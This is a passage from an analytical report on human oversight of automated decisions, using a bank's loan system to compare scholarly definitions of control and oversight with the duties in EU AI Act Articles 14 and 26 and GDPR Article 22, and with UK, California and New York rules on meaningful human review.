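| 24-hour veto | Control | On the loop, synchronous; oversight if the reviewer is prepared and able | First- or second-degree, depending on when the decision counts as made | Control, if the reviewer handles every file |
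| Weekly totals | Oversight, though changing the cut-off is control | On the loop, asynchronous | Second-degree oversight | Oversight |
| Preset €25,000 limit | Choosing the limit is oversight; enforcing it is control | On the loop, anticipatory, if the board can revise it | First-degree influence; oversight in some cases | Control when built in; oversight when the board revises it |
| Applicant's appeal | Remedial oversight | Unclear | Second-degree oversight | Closer to oversight than to control |

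The weekly totals are the easiest case to classify. The lending manager uses them to review decisions that have already taken effect and can change how the system makes the next ones, which counts as some kind of oversight in every column.

The veto is the most contested case. Manheim and Homewood would call it control, because the reviewer is part of day-to-day operations and acts before the decision takes effect. They might add that reading the files is active oversight and only the change itself is control. For Baum and Laux the veto is a switch, since the loan goes through if the reviewer does nothing, and a reviewer with enough preparation and time is an overseer in the full sense. Gaube and colleagues agree that this is oversight, because they class overriding a single output before it does harm as real-time oversight. Laux's earlier scheme gives no clear answer, because the result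 depends on when the decision is made. If the software makes the decision when it produces an answer, the reviewer corrects it afterwards and is a second-degree overseer. If there is no decision until the 24 hours are up, the reviewer can affect the initial decision and is a first-degree overseer.

These writers agree about what the reviewer can do but disagree about which fact should determine whether a veto counts as control or oversight. If it counts as control, a bank with an excellent reviewer and nobody above them has no oversight, which understates the reviewer's contribution. The same bank may conclude that it has done enough if a veto counts as oversight, even though nobody would notice if the reviewer started missing errors. The second mistake is more dangerous, so a bank that adopts Baum and Laux's label should still appoint someone to check the reviewer.

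The sources disagree about the preset limit for a different reason. Manheim and Homewood class a cap in the software as technical control because it works like any other programmed constraint. The board's choice of €25,000 rather than €50,000 is a policy decision, so it belongs to governance. Laux compares such choices to setting the score at which a payment company rejects a card transaction. Whoever sets the score influences every later rejection, though no person judges the individual transactions. He would treat developers who make these choices as overseers only case by case, where users could not otherwise oversee the system effectively. Cullen and Brennan would probably call the board's choice control, since their definition of control includes setting the parameters within which managers can operate.

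Baum and Laux's condition about revision is useful here because the bank can check whether it is met. If the board reviews the limit every quarter and has lowered it when large loans went bad, the limit is part of a working form of oversight. A limit that the board set at launch and cannot change is a design decision, even if the bank's policy document calls it oversight.

Baum and Laux's timings do not cover the appeal. The employee reconsiders the refusal after it has taken effect, which is too late to be synchronous. Asynchronous involvement, as they define it, changes the system's future behaviour, but this employee changes one past decision and may leave the system as it was. The employee is a gate if the appeal is a separate process, but a switch if it is part of the original one. The categories in Manheim and Homewood and in Laux do cover the appeal, because they include corrections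 after the fact. Salgado-Criado finds Laux's second degree close to his own idea of oversight.

### The factory inspector

Manheim and Homewood illustrate a deeper problem using the example of a factory where an automated line makes a product and a human inspector accepts or rejects each item. The inspector does the same work whether we treat the line and the inspector as two separate parts, with the inspector providing active oversight of the line and removing the failures, or as a single system that turns raw materials into accepted products, with the inspector as a human in the loop.

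Suppose the line makes 1,000 items a day, 20 of them faulty, and the inspector catches 15 of those and rejects no good ones. If the inspector is outside the system, the system has a fault rate of 2% and an overseer who catches 75% of the faults. If the inspector is part of the system, it ships 985 items, of which 5 (about 0.5%) are faulty, and it has no overseer unless the factory appoints one.

Similarly, a language model may draft an unacceptable answer and then discard it in a later reasoning step. If the system is defined as only the part that wrote the draft, the later step looks like a correction after the fact. Manheim and Homewood prefer to treat the whole reasoning model as the system, which makes the later step a form of control. If an unacceptable answer gets through, they would say that control existed but failed.

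Their verdict on the bank's veto also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is only the software, the reviewer corrects its output afterwards and is an overseer. If the system includes everything that happens before a loan decision takes effect, the reviewer is part of control. Baum and Laux's verdict is more stable. Once the bank has specified that the decision is the one that takes effect, it only has to ask what happens when the reviewer is away. The reviewer is a gate if decisions wait for their return, and a switch if decisions take effect without them. But the answer still depends on which decision the bank specifies. In a self-driving car, for example, a person may have to confirm each lane change but be far too slow to stop emergency braking, though they may be able to adjust in advance how readily the car brakes.

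Two managers could describe the same inspector in opposite ways without either being wrong. Manheim and Homewood concede that the classification is partly a decision for management, but they deny that it is "purely notational or semantic", because the decision can affect how people run the system.

Manheim and Homewood want an organisation to record, for each method of control or oversight, when it operates, what type it is, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail, and how and when somebody will review it. The conditions are often the most revealing entry. They give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, that safeguard disappears although the car hasn't changed. At the bank, the entry might state that the reviewer needs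 ten minutes for each file. Reviewing 10,000 files would then take 100,000 minutes, or about ten full-time reviewers, and a bank that employs one would have to explain the difference.

Where the system ends also determines what the review has to cover. If the inspector is an overseer, the factory should measure how many faults the inspector misses. If the inspector is a component, the factory should measure how many faulty items reach customers, and someone outside the combined system must be responsible for that figure. The two jobs may call for different people. Laux points out that a doctor using a medical AI system needs to know medicine, while an auditor of the same system may not need a full medical education but will need enough statistics to detect biased recommendations.

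The label can also influence who is held responsible for a mistake. Suppose a part-time worker is refused a loan because the system recorded their wages as zero, and the reviewer let the refusal stand. If the bank calls the reviewer its overseer, its managers will probably ask why the reviewer missed the error, but if it calls the reviewer one component of the lending process, they are more likely to ask why the lending manager designed a process that allows a minute per file. Laux suggests that legal liability may also depend on whether a person helps to make a decision or corrects it afterwards. Manheim and Homewood warn that meeting their requirements for oversight does not by itself ensure that anyone is accountable.

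A bank could abuse this freedom by calling the reviewer an overseer when a regulator asks who oversees the software, and a component when an applicant asks who was responsible for the refusal. The best protection is to make the bank say, before anything goes wrong, where the system ends, and to hold it to the same answer afterwards. The bank may place the reviewer inside or outside the system, but if the reviewer is inside, the bank must be able to name someone else who is outside it.

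## The EU AI Act's duty to build systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The duty starts with design because even a bank's most capable employee can do little to oversee a loan system that shows only the word "refuse" and has no button to reverse it. A company that sold the bank such a system could be in breach before the bank used it to decide any applications.

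This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. An overseer can therefore reduce risk by making wrongful refusals rarer, or by reversing them before the applicant misses a rent payment. This is close to Gaube and colleagues' standard of effectiveness.

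The Act does not state that human oversight is also meant to preserve human autonomy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that legal scholars such as Lena Enqvist often connect the two, as did the EU's non-binding ethics guidelines. An applicant who objects to being judged by a machine at all, however accurately, will find little support in Article 14.

Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The bank's 24-hour delay is built in, while an instruction to have a trained person read every refusal would be for the bank to carry out. Both kinds of measure must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

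### Five abilities, and people to use them

Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its appointed overseers to do. The bank examples are illustrations, since the Act does not specify any particular screen or report.

| What overseers must be able to do | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | The lending manager knows that the system has seen few part-time workers, and gets their approval rate as a separate figure |
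| Remain aware of automation bias | The reviewer's screen shows the applicant's file before it shows the system's answer |
| Interpret the output correctly | The reviewer sees that an applicant scored 540 against a cut-off of 550, mainly because of a low recorded income |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | The reviewer turns a refusal into an approval, or decides an unusual application without the system |
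| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | The lending manager suspends automated decisions, and staff take over the waiting applications |

The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list, so a provider can argue that a simple system needs less. Some items are also less simple than they seem. The meaning of a safe halt is fairly clear for a machine tool, but stopping a loan system will leave nearly 500 applicants without an answer each working day. If the software treated unanswered applications as refusals, pressing the stop button would harm those applicants.

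The provider's duty is of limited use unless deployers assign suitable people to oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

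Following the provider's instructions could be the most expensive part. If the provider requires a ten-minute review of every refusal, and the bank refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 applicants a month, it will need about four full-time reviewers. Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise its own staff, but it could hardly claim to be following these instructions with only one reviewer. A bank that built the system itself would be in an easier position because, as the provider, it would write its own instructions, but it would still have to show that people could oversee the system effectively.

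Article 26 also deems a financial institution to have met the monitoring obligation if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. That obligation, which includes a duty to suspend the system when necessary, is the part of the Act closest to the lending manager's job and to Salgado-Criado's idea of oversight. The detailed rules on that job will therefore come largely from banking law, though the bank must still assign competent overseers.

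### A duty without a definition

Article 3 defines "deep fake" and "floating-point operation" but not "human oversight". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators defined small and medium-sized companies and clarified "safety component", but still did not define "human oversight".

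Lawyers must therefore work out what oversight is from its purpose, the five abilities and the deployer's duties. This flexibility is useful because a surgical robot and a program that sorts job applications need very different kinds of oversight, but it also means two providers could build very different products and both claim to comply. The Act also has no general rule that excludes someone from being an overseer because they are inside the decision process or too far outside it.

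The Act mixes roles that scholars try to keep apart. Under Article 14(5), two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, for instance before a stadium turns a visitor away as a banned supporter. Their check is a step in the decision itself, yet the Act lists it as an addition to the other oversight measures. EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if it is considered disproportionate, so the check can be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

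Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias, causes a similar difficulty. It applies especially to systems that give information or recommendations to people who then make the decision. Read most naturally, it allows the overseer to be the decision-maker, such as a loan officer who reads the system's advice and then approves or refuses the loan. Baum and Laux would describe that officer as in the loop, and Salgado-Criado would describe the officer as part of the control system. The provision could also be read to cover a supervisor who watches the loan officers, but nothing in the text limits it to that case.

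This mixture is less strange in a law about products, because the same software has to serve the officer who takes its advice, the reviewer who corrects it and the manager who can switch it off. A bank can use the scholarly distinctions to divide up the work, but not to argue that a loan officer who makes decisions based on the system's advice falls outside Article 14.

### Which systems, and from when

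Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example, so the bank's system is very likely high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the bank's supplier could not avoid the duty by adding a person to the process. A system's classification depends on the use its provider intends, whether or not a person is involved. If the bank required a reviewer to confirm every loan, the system would still be intended to judge people's creditworthiness. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it cannot be a reason to leave the high-risk class.

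Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, for instance if they perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment, or improve work that a person has already completed. How people use a system may help to show that it does no more than this. A program that sorted loan applications by date might qualify, but the bank's scoring system almost certainly would not. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and assessing someone's finances from their personal data is a standard case of profiling. The supplier also could not split the system into small modules and claim an exemption for each one, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system.

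Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the exemption can cover systems that are dangerous because of automation bias. For example, software may suggest changes after a hiring manager has finished assessing a candidate. The provider may consider this mere support, but a manager who tends to defer to software may adopt every suggestion. Providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies, and no authority checks beforehand. Once a system is exempt, the provision on automation bias no longer applies to it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check the safeguards in Article 14(4)(b) before they claim an exemption.

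The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also deal only with classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place to explain Article 14.

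The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

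According to Modulos, an AI governance company, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt from the obligations unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that installed its loan system in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without meeting Article 14. This gives the bank a reason not to redesign the system, even if a new design would be easier to oversee.

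### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, explains that if a system conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 there was one such standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

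DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited comments until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so, like the Act, it concentrates on providers.

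The draft's contents list is much more detailed than the Act. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. At the bank, these could be the lending manager's weekly totals, an alarm when approvals drop below 55%, and a reviewer who watches decisions as they come out. If the final standard keeps retrospective review, someone who looks only at past decisions could provide one of the recognised measures. That would bring the legal concept closer to what Manheim and Homewood call oversight.

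Other headings deal with problems that Article 14 barely addresses, such as how quickly an overseer must react and cases in which no person could intervene in real time. One clause covers overload, which is relevant to a reviewer with a minute per file, and another covers reviewing who has been given which oversight task. "Disregard", "override" and "reverse" each have their own functional requirements. For biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

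The draft also has a section of terms related to human oversight, so it may supply the definition that the Act lacks. DIN publishes the contents list for free but sells the text, from €105.20. It seems unfortunate that a refused applicant might have to pay to find out what the standard means by oversight.

The international standards bodies are working on separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, which Corrêa and colleagues describe as meant for every type of organisation and the whole life of an AI system. Its draft definition of oversight, quoted earlier, includes control. However, only harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance with the Act, so a provider that followed ISO/IEC 42105 alone would still have to show that it had met Article 14.

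### How would anyone prove a lack of awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little explanation for the choice in the Act's legislative history. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals omit this explanation.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act makes only the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but psychologists also trace the bias to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. The bank's supplier could design an excellent screen, and the bank could undo its effect by giving one reviewer 10,000 files. Laux and Ruschemeier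 suggest reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that a deployer must also enable awareness to the extent that it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, and the text probably doesn't support a stronger claim, because Article 26 does not mention the bias.

Enforcing the duty would be difficult whoever bears it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires effective oversight. A provider may think it has done enough by displaying a warning that people tend to trust computers too much, but they point out that an untested warning may achieve nothing. A regulator who agreed would need evidence that the overseers were biased.

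A single mistake doesn't prove automation bias. If the reviewer let a part-time worker's refusal stand even though the system had recorded the worker's wages as zero, the cause might be automation bias, but it might also be exhaustion, poor training or an honest misreading of the file. Psychologists usually establish a bias by experiment, over many decisions, and re-creating the reviewer's working conditions for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert testimony is the only viable way to prove the bias for now. An expert could examine the training materials and the time stamps in the system's records. Five seconds per refusal would suggest that the reviewer wasn't reading the files, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewer trusted the system too much or had too little time.

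The right answer can also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the system fails the provider's test. The employer's overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds. If the overseer leaves the list unchanged, it is hard to tell whether they trusted the system too much or reached a defensible judgement of their own.

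A provider that fears a fine for automation bias might design the system to make overseers doubt it too much, for example by attaching a warning to every score. Overseers might then reject good outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. The random reviewer described earlier made 288 correct loan decisions wrong without relying too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier note that people sometimes distrust an algorithm even after seeing that it is more accurate than a person, a tendency the Act does not mention. They would prefer standards that refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases.

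They expected the cost to make standards bodies reluctant to require every provider to test for automation bias. The 2026 draft standard nevertheless has a clause on testing for it. If the clause stays in the final standard and is strict enough, a regulator could ask for the provider's test results, which would be far easier to obtain than proof of what a reviewer was thinking.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, raises a more basic doubt about the tasks the law gives overseers. She says that making people formally responsible for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence sets them up for failure. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises her 2026 commentary on Article 14, in which she judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The bank's reviewer has the authority to reverse a refusal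 and may understand the scores, but the working environment falls short because of the caseload.

She also argues that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, and are better at giving those affected a hearing. This is a problem for Article 14, whose five abilities include interpreting and overriding outputs but not listening to applicants. The Act's defenders could answer that Article 14 does not rely on overseers alone, because it gives them particular responsibility for the risks that other requirements have failed to remove. Fink would presumably welcome this, as she warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to relax other safeguards. But it leaves overseers with the errors that providers could not eliminate, which may well be the hardest to spot.

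### What the bank could still leave unwatched

Suppose the bank buys a new loan system in 2028. The supplier must build in the five abilities, and the bank must appoint overseers. The bank would be wise to appoint both the reviewer, who can reverse individual refusals, and the lending manager, who can spot a pattern and stop the system. If the bank appointed only the reviewer, that person would need the authority to stop the system and enough information to know when.

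Even then, much of what Salgado-Criado means by oversight would be missing. In the earlier example, the manager had to choose between a more profitable scoring model and one with a smaller gap between men's and women's approval rates. Article 14 covers the gap, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right, but not the lost profit. It does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. If the system began to approve hundreds of people who could not repay, Article 14 would require the overseers to consider the harm to those borrowers but would not require anyone to protect the bank's profits.

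The duty does not cover many of the bank's other systems. Under the Commission's draft, software that assesses only companies for loans is not high-risk, even if the bank also checks the creditworthiness of an owner who backs the loan. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the bank's software for detecting money laundering will not ordinarily be high-risk either, unless the provider also intends it for judging creditworthiness. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The hotel pricing and retail discount systems that Salgado-Criado studied are probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not require an overseer for them.

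The Act also does little to ensure that anyone checks the overseers. Corrêa and colleagues criticise it for lacking provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. The bank must ensure its reviewer has the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but Article 14 does not require anyone to check later whether the reviewer still catches mistakes.

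## Human involvement as a safeguard for the person affected

Article 14 sets duties for companies but does not itself give a refused loan applicant any rights. Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

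The legal question is therefore narrower than under the AI Act. It is whether a person really took part in the decision about this applicant. This is called meaningful human involvement, and it requires a person who can affect the decision and does. A decision with such involvement is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not restrict it.

### Before the decision or after it

A human can be involved before or after a decision is made. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that Article 22(1) is worded as an individual right but works as a general ban, so a human must normally review the matter before the final decision. Article 22(2) lifts the ban if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if that person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Where a company relies on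 a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person affected to have a human intervene afterwards, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. At the bank, the reviewer is involved before the decision, and the employee who reconsiders refusals is involved after it.

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 on what counts as human involvement. Under the main test, which Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Oversight of the decision must be more than "a token gesture", and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual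 influence on the result, but not if they treat the output as a recommendation and weigh other factors before they decide.

"Actual influence" is hard to test in a single case, because a reviewer who reads the file carefully and agrees with the system does not change the result. The guidelines' example is about what staff do routinely, so the test is best read as requiring that the reviewer was ready to change the decision if the file gave grounds for it.

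The AEPD recommends checking whether the reviewer has the authority to alter the outcome, has the right training, is independent and diligent, and has the means to do the job. An organisation that has invested heavily in a system may undermine reviewers' independence by discouraging them from questioning the system or by limiting how many decisions they can dispute. For example, a bank that told its reviewer to keep overrides below 2% would compromise the reviewer's independence, however well trained the reviewer was.

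The means a reviewer needs include time. The AEPD calculates that someone who had to check decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would have to read 21 pages a minute. The bank's reviewer has about a minute for each loan file, which is enough only if the files are very short.

The Dutch authority, the AP, warns in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no discretion to judge whether information beyond the algorithm's data is relevant. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who could see only the clocking-in times would have no reason to disagree. Likewise, a bank reviewer who sees the same recorded income of zero as the software, and may not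 phone the applicant or ask for a payslip, can do little more than repeat the software's reasoning. The AP doesn't think more discretion is always better, since reviewers have their own biases and a request for more information can burden the applicant.

### When the score is the decision

A company may also be mistaken about where the decision takes place. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the person asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed only the general method and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

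The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. According to the AEPD's summary of the judgment, an agency that automatically produces a score from personal data makes an automated decision under Article 22 if it sends the score to another company and that company relies decisively on it when deciding about the person. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender often could not explain a score it had not calculated.

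Suppose the bank bought its scores from an agency and refused almost everyone below 550. Having a member of staff sign each refusal would not change the agency's legal position, because the score would already have determined the outcome. If staff regularly approved people with low scores after looking at their savings and employment, the score might no longer be decisive. The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes decisive, so a lender and its agency could reasonably disagree about whether the score is decisive in their case.

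Baum and Laux met the same difficulty when they tried to say who is in the loop, because the answer depended on the decision in question. The court has limited the freedom to choose which step is treated as the decision by allowing an earlier step to count.

### A proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 has not changed in 2026, but it may soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to data protection rules alongside its amendments to the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The member states' governments seemed to share some of these doubts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's basic structure.

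The draft that the Council of the EU (2026), where those governments negotiate, discussed in May nonetheless included one change, to the exception for contracts. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision. At present, a bank that relies on this exception may face the objection that its own staff used to decide loans well enough.

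The governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, before the two sides negotiate. If the May wording is kept, a bank will have less reason to have a person review every decision before it is made, and applicants will depend more on the person who hears their complaint afterwards.

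### How three other laws describe the reviewer

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not qualify.

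California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology are more exact. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

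New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, required "meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated systems for functions such as delivering public benefits. Legislators amended the Act in 2025 and shifted its emphasis to disclosing automated hiring tools and inventorying the state's AI systems. The 2024 definition of meaningful human review is therefore better evidence of what legislators thought such review involves than of what agencies must do today.

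| | Understanding | Information | Authority | Actual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2018) | Competence to change the decision | All the relevant data | To change the decision | Real influence on the result, not a token gesture |
| UK Act (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision |
| California regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | To make or change the decision on the basis of the analysis | Must review and analyse |
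| New York Act (2024 wording) | Understands the system's risks, limits and functions, and has training | Not specified | To approve, deny or modify the decision | Review, oversight and control of the process |

California's definition would be the easiest to apply to the bank. If the reviewer never opened a file, then nobody analysed the output, whatever the reviewer's training or seniority. The UK's wording probably leads to the same result, but a court or regulator would have to supply the reasoning. New York's definition covers reviewers who oversee the process as well as the decision, so it comes closest to describing the lending manager, but it also requires the power to change the decision under review.

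A bank that fails the test faces different consequences in the EU, the UK and California, and stricter consequences give it more to gain by claiming that a person was involved. In the EU the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK the bank may generally go ahead if it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. In California a business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and usually let people opt out, but it can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The Californian rules might not apply to a bank at all, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that a federal law already covers.

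### Three flawed assumptions

All these tests describe the reviewer and the review. In a 2025 paper that it does not offer as legal interpretation, the EDPS also judges oversight by whether it improves decisions and outcomes.

Human review can satisfy one approach and fail the other. Suppose that 400 of the bank's 10,000 decisions are wrong. A team of conscientious reviewers reads every file, corrects 50 wrong decisions and reverses 50 right ones, so 400 are still wrong. The team has probably satisfied the guidelines on Article 22, since competent people considered each case and influenced the results. Under the EDPS's definitions, their work was neither meaningful nor effective. Article 22 gives applicants a person's attention, which some people value for reasons of dignity, but it doesn't guarantee them a more accurate decision.

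The EDPS lists several assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, including that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to classify suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS concludes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and build in effective oversight.

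However, frequent agreement alone is weak evidence. The EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this might reflect justified trust. If the bank's system is right 96% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 96% of cases, slightly more often than the Spanish police did. The presumption is still useful because it would make the bank produce better evidence, such as how long the reviewer spent on each file and what else they looked at.

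Another assumption is that people can override a system in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers formally met the requirement of authority, which shows why a regulator should also check whether staff can use that authority.

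The EDPS also warns against assuming that reviewers have fitting intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared tax records with the income welfare claimants had reported and sent out debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS believes they had the power and understanding to override the system. But managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. None of the four tests in the table covers a reviewer's motives. The AEPD comes closest by requiring independence, which would at least lead an inspector to ask how the organisation rewards its reviewers.

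### Three legal forms of overseer

The Durham officers, the Polish advisers and the Australian staff all had "human oversight" of a system, but their jobs were quite different. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026; ADM is automated decision-making) that researchers and policymakers too often treat oversight as one generic thing. He says experimenters try to draw general findings from highly stylised simulations, philosophers praise human agency without real examples of automation, and writers who borrow from engineering treat every arrangement as effectively equivalent. In his view, this hides what oversight does inside an organisation.

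He distinguishes three forms of oversight that the law may require, in which the overseer is a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". They differ in the overseer's relationship to the organisation that controls the automation, how much agency the overseer has, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

The reviewer in Article 22 seems to fit the first form, because the law calls for someone who reaches their own decision. The overseer in Article 14, who monitors a system and can stop it, looks more like a system operator. The phrase "supply chain input" suggests someone whose judgement a company buys as one component of a service. If the bank paid an outside firm per file to check its refusals, the firm's staff might be an example. They might read each file carefully without knowing how the bank uses their answers, and have no way to tell the bank that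 part-time workers' wages keep appearing as zero.

Goldenfein's more provocative claim is that oversight rules work as a management tool, letting an organisation balance compliance, efficiency and liability by choosing where to put people and on what terms. This is plausible for the bank. A reviewer with a 24-hour veto costs one salary, barely slows the system, may take the decisions outside Article 22, and gives the bank somebody to blame. The bank could want these benefits without caring whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

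He also maintains that empirical studies consistently show that human oversight does not improve a system's performance. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about stylised experiments, because if the experiments are too artificial to support general conclusions, they cannot show that oversight generally fails.

### The bank's 24-hour veto

Suppose the bank's records show that the reviewer opened 1,500 of last month's 10,000 files and spent between six and seven minutes on each. The bank can argue that a person was meaningfully involved in those 1,500 decisions, even where the reviewer did not change the decision. The other 8,500 decisions were very probably based solely on automated processing. The reviewer could have changed any of them, but the guidelines require the person to consider the relevant data, and the reviewer never opened those files.

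Article 22 protects each applicant separately, so the bank cannot make up for the applications its reviewer didn't consider carefully by pointing to the month's other reviews. The EDPS makes a related point about sampling, in which people check only some of a system's decisions. Sampling may be the only practical way to monitor a large system, but errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, leaving the people affected with no immediate route to redress.

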